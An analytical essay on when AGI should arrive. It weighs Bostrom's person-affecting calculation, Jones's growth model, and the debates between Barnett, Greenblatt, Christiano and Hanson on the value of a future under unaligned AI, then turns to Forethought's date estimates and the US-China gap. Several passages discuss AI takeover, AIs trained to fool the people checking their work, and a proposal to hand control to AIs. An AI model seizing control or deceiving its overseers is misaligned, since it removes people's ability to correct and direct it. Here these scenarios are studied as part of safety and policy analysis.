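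Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch because it gives more weight to the groups who gain from haste. The result could be different if someone who has lived about seventy years has already had a full life and gains little from living longer. Old people would then have less to gain from AGI, and young people would have a stronger claim to protection from an early launch.

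Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view because he thinks life seems complete in old age mainly when old age brings illness, loneliness and decline, which a successful AGI could remove. Even now, many old people want to keep living. In a study he cites by Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

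But Bostrom's argument about poor people depends on their receiving the benefits. He sets aside most questions about who would get what, and his calculation gives everyone 1,400 years. Suppose a poor person has only a one in ten chance of getting the new treatments and otherwise keeps their 40 years. A successful launch would then give them 176 years on average, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. The gain would be smaller still for someone who expected a safe but selfishly controlled AGI to leave them worse off. People who distrust whoever will control AGI therefore have less reason to hurry, even if they are poor.

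### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary of the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The total risk therefore grows the longer the AI runs, whereas in Bostrom's model people face the risk once, at launch.

Jones found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. A calculation in the spirit of his model shows why. Let g be the yearly growth that AI brings, d the yearly risk of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If nothing else makes the economy grow, running the AI a little longer is worth it as long as

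g / d > v

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and gain less from another rise in income. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, and that v is 6 today. The planner should stop when v reaches 10. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, v reaches 10 after 40 years, and the total risk is about 33 per cent. If extra income loses its value faster, with γ at 2 instead of 1, the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

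Jones also found that the planner should accept a much greater total risk if AI reduces mortality, which brings his result closer to Bostrom's. Rich people gain little from more consumption but may still want many more years of life, so they may risk death to live longer even if they wouldn't risk it for more money. On the person-affecting view, the case for haste therefore depends mostly on medicine. Someone who expects AGI to make people rich but not to lengthen their lives should be far more cautious than Bostrom's figures suggest.

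One weakness of assuming a constant yearly risk is that the planner cannot make the AI safer by waiting. Houlden's 2024 post extends the model so that pauses and spending can improve safety, which gives the planner a useful alternative to running a dangerous AI now. Aschenbrenner (2020) gave a reason for haste that does not depend on longer lives. He argued that faster growth could help humanity survive in the long run, even if it raised the risk for a while, because richer societies can spend more on safety.

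### Gambling with everyone's lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the attitude behind Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects that the paper does not mention consent, although a launch would put everyone's life at risk. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, since a surgeon does not operate on a conscious patient who refuses.

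Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he does not claim that a favourable calculation gives anyone the right to launch. Replying to a similar complaint from a reader, he said that one can study how a decision would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. A patient may want to know the odds before choosing. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but Häggström's objection still applies to anyone who acts on it without asking the people concerned.

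Häggström also doubts that the calculation describes what people want. He guesses that most would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, Bostrom has greatly overestimated how much they value a longer life. But Häggström offers no survey evidence for this, and seriously ill people might answer differently. Bostrom's allowance for caution does not settle the matter either, because it relies on studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same formula applies to a life of 1,400 years.

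Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a launch that certainly killed 97 per cent of humanity and gave the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would be as good as a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, yet the second is arguably worse, because survivors of the first could have children and rebuild.

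When a reader raised this, he replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises average life expectancy, not when its risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, and that a lottery would leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which matters to people who care about equality. These replies explain why someone might reject the lottery, but not why extinction should count for no more than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

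That is the most serious gap in the calculation, because many existing people want humanity to continue. Bostrom does consider what existing people want for one another, but he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man might want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Häggström replies that this leaves out his own concern for generations not yet born. Nobody alive today needs an early AGI for the sake of unborn people, so nothing cancels that concern, and it favours waiting.

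Critics have also pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to bet humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. In reply to readers, Bostrom argued that governments spend much more on their present populations than on the distant future. But caring more about living people is different from not minding if humanity ends with them.

Suppose that, in the main example, a person also values humanity's survival as much as a certain number of extra years of their own life, and the state risk is 0.2 per cent a year. If that number is zero, the best wait is about 4 years, as before. If it is 1,400, the length of the life AGI might give them, the best wait is between 10 and 11 years. If it is 14,000, the best wait is about 22 years, close to the 27 years that is best on the impersonal view.

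Häggström suspects that Bostrom chose the person-affecting view so that he could argue for haste and then, if challenged, say he was only exploring an assumption. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations to a later paper that may never appear. Bostrom does say at the start of the paper that other factors also affect which timeline is best overall. He later told readers that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view and so worth working out separately. If that is how he means it, the short waits he arrives at are right only for people who give no weight to anyone not yet born, and everyone else should hope for a longer wait.

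## How much would be lost if AI did not share one's values?

The case for waiting decades has so far assumed that U, the value of a future under an AI that does not share one's values, is zero. The higher U is, the less reason there is to delay AGI to prevent a takeover.

Distrust of AI affects which timeline one should hope for only through the gap between A, the value of the future if AI shares one's values, and U, its value if AI does not. Someone could be sure that AI will not share their values and still have no preference about when it arrives, if both futures look equally good to them.

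If A is 1, a takeover costs 1 − U, and the value of launching at time T is

V(T) = S(T) × [1 − p(T) × (1 − U)]

If p falls at a rate r and the yearly state risk is h, waiting stops paying when

p = h / ((r + h)(1 − U))

The table applies this to the main example, with p at 30 per cent today, r at 10 per cent and h at 0.2 per cent.

| U | p when waiting stops paying | Best wait | Value of launching now | Value on the best date |
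|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3% | 31 years | 55% | 92% |
| 0 | 2% | 27 years | 70% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 20 years | 85% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 4 years | 97.0% | 97.2% |

If U is above about 0.93, there is no reason to wait. Below that, the best wait depends surprisingly little on U. Someone who thinks a takeover would destroy half the value of the future should still hope for a wait of 20 years, compared with 27 for someone who thinks it would destroy everything. The first person has less to gain from waiting, though, at 9 percentage points instead of 23.

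The best date depends only on the ratio of U to A. Halving a person's estimates of both would not change the date, so a low opinion of AI's future is a reason to wait only if they have a higher opinion of the alternative.

### Guesses at U

In 2018 Paul Christiano asked when an AI that was not trying to do what its makers wanted would still be a good successor to humanity. By this he meant an AI he would rather give control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor needs a U of at least 0.9. He guessed that the value of what such AIs did on their own terms would make up for about 25 per cent of what people lost by failing to align them, but he thought more reflection could lower this to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. In the main example, the best wait is 24 years if U is 0.25,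 27 years if U is zero, and four years or fewer if U is above 0.9.

Christiano doubted the common intuition that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever they do. People with this intuition think of AIs as children, but he thought it just as realistic to compare them to corporations. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximising some equivalent of profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. He also thought that whether an AI deserves kind treatment is a separate question from whether people should be glad if it gets what it wants. A conscious AI might deserve compassion even if it would do nothing worthwhile with a galaxy. He worried that people would confuse these questions, especially once companies could design AIs to seem sympathetic.

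But he also thought that some unaligned AIs could be good successors. Many people would hesitate to wrong a decent alien civilisation for the sake of their own, and some AIs might resemble such aliens. He illustrated this with a thought experiment in which a civilisation simulates the evolution of another, tests whether its members would hand over their own world to decent strangers rather than risk extinction, and gives them control only if they would. If every decent civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would have to risk extinction. He called the scheme "completely insane" and hopelessly impractical. The thought experiment supports the claim that good successors are possible, but gives no reason to think that AI companies are building one.

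Two later estimates come from an exchange in December 2023 under Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023). ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and "x-risk" is the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought a future run by AIs that had seized control would have 10 to 30 per cent of the value of one that humans controlled. Matthew Barnett, a critic of delaying AI, gave four figures:

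- Aligned AI built tomorrow: 100 per cent
- Aligned AI built in 100 years: 50 per cent
- Unaligned AI built tomorrow: 15 per cent
- Unaligned AI built in 100 years: 25 per cent

Their estimates of U overlap, and in the main example both imply a best wait of 24 to 26 years. They differ on how much is lost through delay itself. Barnett cares most about the people, communities and values that exist today, and much of that will be gone in a century. For him, even a perfectly aligned AI therefore loses half its value if it comes 100 years late. If his values change at a steady rate over the century, the best wait in the main example drops to about 11 years.

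They also disagreed about when to stop waiting. Greenblatt thought people who care mainly about the long-run future should go ahead once another year of delay would cut the risk of disaster by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. In the main example, reaching that point takes between 34 and 57 years, which is longer than the best wait because he estimated the other risks to be lower. For someone who counts only existing people, and who gains less and less from extra wealth and centuries of life, he suggested a threshold of one percentage point a year, which is reached after 11 years. Barnett proposed going ahead when the total risk falls to about 10 per cent, which also takes 11 years, though he added that the reduction a delay could achieve matters more than the total.

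None of these figures rests on much research. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about his exact numbers. Greenblatt had spent about a day on the question and guessed that the people whose judgement he would trust had spent less than three working years on it in total.

### Is it a prejudice to prefer human control?

Barnett's argument against delay does not depend on his four figures. In *The standard case for delaying AI* he objects to applying the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* to AI. An asteroid that wiped out complex life on Earth would leave nobody to build a civilisation among the stars, but AIs that replaced humans could build one themselves. He concludes that people who want to delay AI for the sake of the long-run future are usually favouring the human species, even if they think they are favouring welfare in general.

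In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) applies the same idea to three moral views. The first is total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, whoever enjoys it. He finds no clear reason on this view to prefer aligned AI, because aligned and unaligned AI would both satisfy somebody's preferences. On the second view, the survival of the human species matters for its own sake, which clearly supports delay. The third view, which is close to the person-affecting view, supports work on alignment but not a long delay. Barnett holds a mixture of the first and third views. On the first alone, his U would be close to 1, far above the 15 per cent he gave when he included everything he cares about.

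He compares an AI takeover to one generation replacing another. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and people with somewhat different values will take over the world. He thinks it would be terrible if AI killed everyone, but not far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades.

Barnett offers a choice between two futures to show that most people care little about the human species as such. In the first, everyone alive lives another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone lives two brutal years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes over. Barnett expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the futures differ both in how living people fare and in who comes afterwards. A fairer test would give living people the same lives in both futures and vary only whether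 humans or aliens follow. Many people who chose the utopia might then choose humans.

Some of Barnett's critics answered that they were not trying to be impartial. A person can want the future to contain friendship, humour and love because they value those things, without claiming that they are objectively valuable. On this view, caring about human values is no more a prejudice than caring about one's own children. Barnett replied that people should replace "human values" with "North American values" and see whether the argument still sounds fair. That is a good test of whether someone is choosing arbitrarily whose values to favour, but it does not show that they have to be indifferent to what the future contains.

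Another reply is compatible with impartiality. A commenter on Barnett's 2024 post imagined a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds a thousand, including the commenter's own. An aligned AI that weighted all human values equally would give the commenter's values a weight of one in a thousand, while an AI that picked its values at random would give them an expected weight of one in a million. Utilitarians can reason in the same way, since at least some humans are utilitarians. So even if people know nothing about AI's values, human control looks better to anyone who holds one of humanity's sets of values.

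Barnett's best answer is that AIs' values will not be random, because companies train AIs largely on human writing. He also points out that most humans aren't utilitarians. People keep natural habitats as they are even when wild animals suffer there, and they breed vast numbers of animals to eat. An AI that had absorbed human moral ideas but not all of these preferences might promote welfare better than humans do.

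Greenblatt thinks this overlooks how an AI would come to be in control. He would rather give the universe to aliens, whose future he put at 50 to 90 per cent of the value of a human one, than to an AI that had seized power. Barnett found this bizarre, since AIs learn from human data and their makers try to align them, and neither is true of aliens. But U describes only AIs that take over, and Greenblatt thinks a takeover is evidence that alignment failed. He imagines training that repeatedly rewards an AI for fooling the people who check its work. Barnett was not persuaded, because evolution also rewarded deception in humans, and people may lie about what they would do as dictators.

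Greenblatt is right that an AI's takeover is evidence about its values. Suppose that 80 per cent of the AIs companies might build have decent values, and that 5 per cent of these and half of the others would seize control. Then about 71 per cent of the AIs that took over would have bad values, although only 20 per cent of all the AIs would. Estimating U from the average behaviour of today's models is therefore a mistake. The size of the error depends on whether decent AIs would ever take over, which nobody has measured.

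### Conscious AI, and AI that makes others suffer

If nobody in an AI civilisation could feel anything, a person who values only experience would set U at zero. Barnett thinks consciousness is unlikely to be that rare. Octopuses and humans are both widely believed to be conscious, and their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than half a billion years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Most leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do too.

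But even a conscious AI might do little good. Christiano thinks an AI's goals matter far more than its experiences, because its goals determine what happens to everything else. If it wanted to make some product and its factories happened to have pleasant experiences, that would be worth much less than a civilisation that set out to create good lives. Greenblatt criticised Barnett's 2024 post on similar grounds. He expects most future value to come from people or AIs who deliberately create it, rather than from side effects of economic activity. Barnett replied that an AI might pursue its own happiness, and that this happiness would count as much as happiness created out of kindness.

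Learning whether AI will be conscious would not change the best wait much. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AIs will be conscious, and a civilisation of conscious AIs would be worth half as much as a human one. U is then 0.25 and the best wait is 24 years. If we learned that AIs would be conscious, U would rise to 0.5 and the best wait would fall to 20 years.

Suffering could matter much more, because it can push U below zero. A reader of Christiano's essay quoted an argument for how this might happen. Animals seem to have evolved pain because it guides behaviour effectively. A superintelligence that built huge numbers of simpler minds to work for it might give them pain for the same reason. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with one another, but an AI with no rivals might have no use for it. However, if only minds with a particular kind of self-awareness can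 suffer, there may be few victims, and very intelligent workers may not need anything as crude as pain to motivate them.

If U is below about −2.3, launching at today's 30 per cent risk is worse than extinction. If U is −10, the best wait in the main example is 51 years. These extreme-sounding figures follow if one believes that a future full of suffering would be many times worse than a good future would be good.

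Even an AI that merely created nothing of value might be worse than a nuclear war. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might eventually settle the nearby galaxies, but an AI that expanded through them would leave no room for one. If a person values a universe without humans at 20 per cent of a good human future, and a universe filled by such an AI at zero, the best wait for AGI is about two years longer than in the main example.

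### Would future humans share one's values?

The economist Robin Hanson objects that people who fear AI's values should also fear their own descendants' values. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that people can infer little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful, just as nobody could have predicted from evolution that humans would like ice cream and contraception. Hanson thinks this reasoning would apply to "any changed descendants, not just AIs". Culture and selection will change humans too, so if change destroys nearly all value, that will happen with or without AI.

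He considers the reply that AI will change faster, but he thinks human culture also changes quickly, and he doesn't see why speed in clock time should matter. Another reply is that AI's desires are easier to reshape than human ones, but he thinks culture makes humans very adaptable too. He also doubts that joy is rare, that training reveals nothing about later goals, or that people can influence AI only at the beginning.

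Commenters on Hanson's post disagreed about how predictable goals are. One thought the taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because any creature with limited abilities relies on rough signals that something is useful, and new products can trigger those signals. Another replied that this doesn't explain poetry, chess or monasteries. A third compared AIs to dogs, which people made friendly by controlling which ones bred. The comparison supports some optimism about AIs that people still control, but U is about AIs that have escaped that control.

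The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks Hanson's criticism into steps in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. People who worry about AI fear it more than they fear future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, break the law and create a worthless future. Hanson denies that AIs are more likely to do these things, so he sees no reason for the extra fear. But Carlsmith points out that someone could accept Hanson's view of the facts without becoming more relaxed about AI. If they learnt that human values were also drifting towards a worthless future, they could decide to prevent both humans and AIs from creating one.

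A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that value drift is not acceptable just because it has always happened, since earlier humans would not have approved of how values changed after them. The commenter adds that AI makes the problem more urgent because everything changes faster.

Hanson's argument lowers A in the formula. If human-controlled futures are worth half as much as one hoped, and a future under AI with other values would be worth a quarter of that original hope, the ratio of U to A is one half, and the best wait falls from 24 years to 20. The reason for waiting disappears only if one expects future humans to be as alien as AI. That seems unlikely for the next few generations, who will inherit the same kind of brain and much of the same culture. It is more plausible for people living a million years from now, but someone deciding whether to hope for AGI in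 2030 or 2050 has to compare AI with the humans of 2050.

### Doubt about one's own values

A person may also suspect that their own values are wrong and that AI's different values could be better. This raises U only to the extent that the AI would be right where the person is wrong. Suppose the person sees a 20 per cent chance that their values are so mistaken that a future built on them would be worthless. That lowers A to 0.8. If an AI with other values would be right in a tenth of those cases, U is only 0.02, and the best wait remains about 27 years. Even if it would be right in all of them, U is 0.2, a quarter of A, and the best wait is still 24 years, so modest self-doubt is a poor reason to hurry.

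It could even be a reason to wait. People have often discovered that they were badly wrong about morality, and a society that had permanently fixed its values two centuries ago might still have slavery. If reflection raised A by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait in the main example would rise from 27 years to 34. If it raised A by 0.2 per cent a year or more, the improvement would outweigh the state risk, and people should wait for as long as the improvement continued.

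This argument assumes that people have to finish reflecting before AGI arrives. Christiano thinks an aligned AI would let them continue afterwards, which is his main reason for preferring an aligned AI even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. People who keep control can still hand it over later. The argument for reflecting first is therefore strongest if whoever launches AGI would make its values permanent. Barnett objects that delay doesn't simply keep humanity's options open, because most people alive today would die before a long reflection ended, and other people would make the choice.

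Someone with serious doubts about human judgement might want a wise AI to decide instead. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes eventually giving AIs most of the important decisions. The pseudonymous blogger wrote it in June while visiting Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He wants AIs that change their values in response to good moral arguments, not ones that preserve present human opinion. They would have to meet six conditions first:

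- There is strong evidence that they are not secretly pursuing other goals.
- They are good at moral philosophy, and sometimes reach conclusions that people do not already hold.
- They are willing to change their values, and do not make their current ones permanent.
- Their preferences are stable, and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, and vastly more intelligent than humans before they take over most of them.
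- They have made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company.

He guesses that a future without such a handover would resemble today's world, in which few people try to work out what would be best. He thinks such a future would have less than 10 per cent of the value of a compromise between reasonable moral views. If there are objective moral truths to aim for, he thinks that compromise would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best possible future. On these guesses, ordinary human control would lose more than 99 per cent of the future's possible value.

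To protect people from losing out, he suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with more distant resources. Governments could require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before gaining any power, so that no company could build an AI that served its own interests.

The second condition is the hardest to check. If an AI reaches a moral conclusion that people reject, the conclusion may be wise or wrong, and people would have to judge it by the same standards that, under the proposal, they should distrust. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests, but philosophers disagree about many of the questions that matter most.

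The proposal is enthusiastic about AI but gives little support for hurrying. It says that handing the world to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, and that people should normally wait until they have solved alignment. It is mostly about whether to hand over control, not when. But it raises concerns about some near-term efforts to prevent a handover, because they could make it less likely ever to happen. Someone who agrees with the proposal can hope for a long timeline and still oppose laws that would keep humans in charge forever.

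### When an average hides the worst cases

Someone unsure about U might put its average value into the formula. Suppose they think a takeover has a 99 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 0.5, and a 1 per cent chance of leading to one full of suffering, worth −100. The average is about −0.5, although the future would almost certainly have positive value. The best wait is then 31 years, compared with 20 if they ignored the worst case.

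The result depends almost entirely on the chance of the terrible future, which nobody can estimate well. If that chance is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the best wait is 22 years. If it is 2 per cent, the best wait is about 36 years. Anyone who gives a precise average for U without explaining where this probability came from has left out the most important part of the estimate.

The average U also doesn't show whether waiting would prevent the worst outcomes. In the example, the total chance of a terrible future today is 0.3 per cent, or 1 per cent of the 30 per cent chance of a takeover. The formula assumes that this risk falls along with the rest of p. Under that assumption, waiting 31 years adds 37 percentage points to the value of the launch. If ordinary alignment research instead reduces every danger except this one, the average U today is the same, but the best wait falls to 24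 years and the gain to 10 points, because waiting no longer reduces the risk that made it look so valuable.

Research could even make some terrible outcomes more likely. An AI with no interest in humans might replace them, while one that researchers had almost aligned might keep them alive in conditions they would hate. If research turned some failures of the first kind into failures of the second kind, p could fall while U got worse. A person who fears suffering more than extinction should therefore hope for extra years only if researchers will spend some of them on preventing these outcomes in particular.

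## Would the world be better placed if trustworthy AI came later?

An aligned AI does what somebody intends, so the value of solving alignment depends on whose intentions it follows. A person may distrust the head of an AI company, a president or a foreign government as much as they distrust the AI itself. In this section, A is the average value of all the futures in which misaligned AI does not take control, including those in which the wrong people control an aligned AI. A can be higher or lower depending on when AGI arrives.

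If A changes over time and a misaligned takeover is worth nothing, waiting is worth it as long as

−p′ / (1 − p) + A′ / A > h

where A′ / A is the yearly change in A as a share of itself. Small changes matter a great deal. If A fell by 1 per cent a year, the best wait in the main example would drop from 27 years to about 10.

### Alignment can help the wrong people

A would-be dictator has little use for an AI whose goals nobody can set, because he can't rely on it to carry out a long plan. He can rely on AI for this once developers know how to make it do what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many present alignment methods therefore reduce the danger from AI while increasing the danger from the people who use it.

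One common method is to have people or another AI compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This makes it more helpful to terrorists as well as chemists. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. Another method, representation engineering, directly changes the activity inside a model and can make it more or less honest. At present this requires access to the model's internals, which developers have and ordinary users don't, unless somebody publishes or steals the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by developers the most straightforward case, because developers' job is to change how models behave. A government could also force developers to misuse a model.

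If an AI served everyone's interests equally, there would be no excluded group for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this would avoid the problem in principle, but whoever can retrain such an AI can make it serve a narrower group. A very capable AI that was determined to resist misuse would be harder to redirect. However, customers want assistants that do as they ask, and many safety researchers try to build AI that people can correct, and therefore also redirect.

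An example shows when the trade-off matters. Suppose p is 30 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that whoever controls an aligned AI uses it to seize power. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent. If research cuts p to 10 per cent, that chance rises to 81 per cent. The overall chance that people seize power also rises, from 7 to 9 per cent, because AI is more likely to stay under human control. If better control also tempts more people to misuse AI, and the chance that whoever controls it seizes power rises to 30 per cent, the chance of avoiding both disasters falls back to 63 per cent.

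Alignment research is still worthwhile unless it increases misuse by about that much, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend abandoning it. They think some measures would reduce both misalignment and misuse, such as less racing between developers, independent assessments before release, and legal liability for harm. They also favour research on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour harder to change with cleverly written prompts. Someone who distrusts the people in charge of AI gains much more from extra years if governments use that time for this kind of work than if researchers only get better at making AI obey.

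### What more time could improve

Seizing power is easiest when one company or government suddenly gets far ahead. A later AGI might make such a lead less likely, because takeoff would probably be slower. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that an early takeoff would rely mainly on better software, which improves fastest, whereas a later one might have to wait for chip factories.

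A slower takeoff gives governments more warning. Forethought expects this to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, such as engineered pandemics and coups. With more time, researchers would also understand these problems better. They have analysed AI-assisted coups in depth only in the last few years, and they would have eight more years to do so if AGI arrived in 2035 instead of 2027.

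Officials and companies would also have had longer to get used to AI. They might make better decisions with its help, though AI could also spread misinformation and help more people build weapons. Forethought only weakly expects the benefits to outweigh the harms.

But if AGI is aligned, people could perhaps launch it early and ask it to solve these problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some of them will arise too soon for that. People who already have money, political office and soldiers could take over a country with help from AI that isn't capable enough to do so alone. Human takeovers may therefore become possible before AI takeover does, and before superintelligence exists to prevent them. If such a group later controlled the superintelligence, nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

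Institutions also take time to change. The paper predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a four-year presidential term would span forty years' worth of new technology. Voters might have no chance to correct a bad choice before the important decisions were made. Treaties can also take years to negotiate, however good the advice is.

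Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, because the winner no longer has a reason to share. Before then, the United States and China could promise to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever of them wins. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

A later date could make such a deal easier if it made the race more even. Suppose each government values power by the square root of its share, so that the first half of the world's power is worth more to it than the second. A government with a 50 per cent chance of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share above 25 per cent, so two evenly matched rivals have a lot of room to bargain. In a one-sided race, a leader with a 95 per cent chance would insist on about 90 per cent, so it has much less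 to gain from a deal.

### Estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's note includes a rough calculation of how the value of the future depends on when AI can do all AI research without people. Two Forethought researchers, called Mia and Will in the note, each guessed four probabilities for three possible dates. Every probability is conditional on misaligned AI not taking over and on the conditions above it in the table being met.

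| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
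| All four, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are "good enough" if they would lead to the best values after careful reflection. The last condition fails if, for example, people lock in their values too early or groups with different values cannot agree on a compromise. Mia and Will assume that nearly all of the future's expected value depends on meeting all four conditions, so they multiply the probabilities.

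On Mia's figures, a 2035 arrival is 29 per cent better than 2027 and 93 per cent better than 2045. On Will's, it is 54 per cent better than 2027 and 58 per cent better than 2045. Mia appears to have miscalculated her total for 2045, because her four probabilities multiply to 0.157, not 0.14. With that correction, 2035 is about 75 per cent better than 2045 on her figures, and is still the best of the three dates.

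Both expect 2027 to be worse than 2035, mainly because a very fast takeoff would make it easier for a few people to seize power, or for people to lock in their values hastily. They expect 2045 to be worse mainly because China would be more likely to lead.

These guesses change the answer in the main example. If p is 30 per cent in 2027, it falls to 13 per cent by 2035 and 5 per cent by 2045. With p included and Mia's slip corrected, 2035 is 61 per cent better than 2027 on her figures and 93 per cent better on Will's. But 2045 is only 1 per cent better than 2027 on Mia's figures and 31 per cent better on Will's. After 2035, A falls by about 5 per cent a year on both sets of guesses, while safety research raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by less than 2 per cent a year. Somebody who accepted these guesses would hope for AGI around 2035, not in the 2050s.

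Forethought thinks AI takeover is probably less likely on longer timelines, but it points out that today's models gain a detailed understanding of human values by learning from human writing. A later AGI might be trained with a different method, such as learning from scratch to win games, and be harder to align.

Mia and Will warn against relying on their ranking of the dates. They had expected later dates to be better, because an early AGI seemed so chaotic, but became much less sure after doing the calculation. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the earliest date best. They think the more important point is the general one that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on what would happen afterwards. Their numbers are most useful for showing which assumptions affect the result.

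### What if China leads?

The most important of these assumptions is that the future would be worse if China had a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Mia gives China a 10 per cent chance of getting one if the date is 2027, and thinks power would become extremely concentrated in half of those cases, which adds 5 percentage points to the total risk. Mia gives the United States an 85 per cent chance, with a 22 per cent risk of a coup if it gets the advantage, which adds about 19 points. For 2045, the same calculation gives 25 points from China and 2 from the United States. Waiting therefore hardly changes the total risk that a few people end up with nearly all the power, but it shifts most of that risk from the United States to China.

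Suppose instead that a Chinese lead were only as risky as an American one, and that the probabilities of good values and good reflection did not fall after 2035. Mia's total would then be 0.32 for 2045 and 0.31 for 2035, so the later date would no longer be worse. She expects those two probabilities to fall partly because of her concern about China, but also because she worries that AI will spread ideas that corrupt people's values. Still, without the assumption about China, the case against a late date is much weaker.

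Estimates from 2026 of the AI gap between China and the US seem contradictory, partly because some measure it in test scores and others in time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But a model that scores almost as well as the leader may still have arrived months after American models reached the same level. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

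It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May an American government agency put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and thought the gap was growing, while an independent index showed the gap holding steady. By July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese models whose weights anyone can download were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on one index that month, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by September. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported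 that the gap might widen to nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to train their models on the outputs of American ones.

This evidence suggests that an American company would probably lead if AGI came in 2027, though a lead of seven months would be decisive only if takeoff were very fast. The evidence is of little use for predicting who would lead in 2045. By then the outcome may depend more on who can build chips and factories fastest, and Forethought thinks China could have the advantage there. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* agrees that China has a better chance in industrial automation than in AI models, but expects such a lead to be less decisive and less permanent. The two countries may also be pursuing different goals. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026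 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors rather than to achieve AGI.

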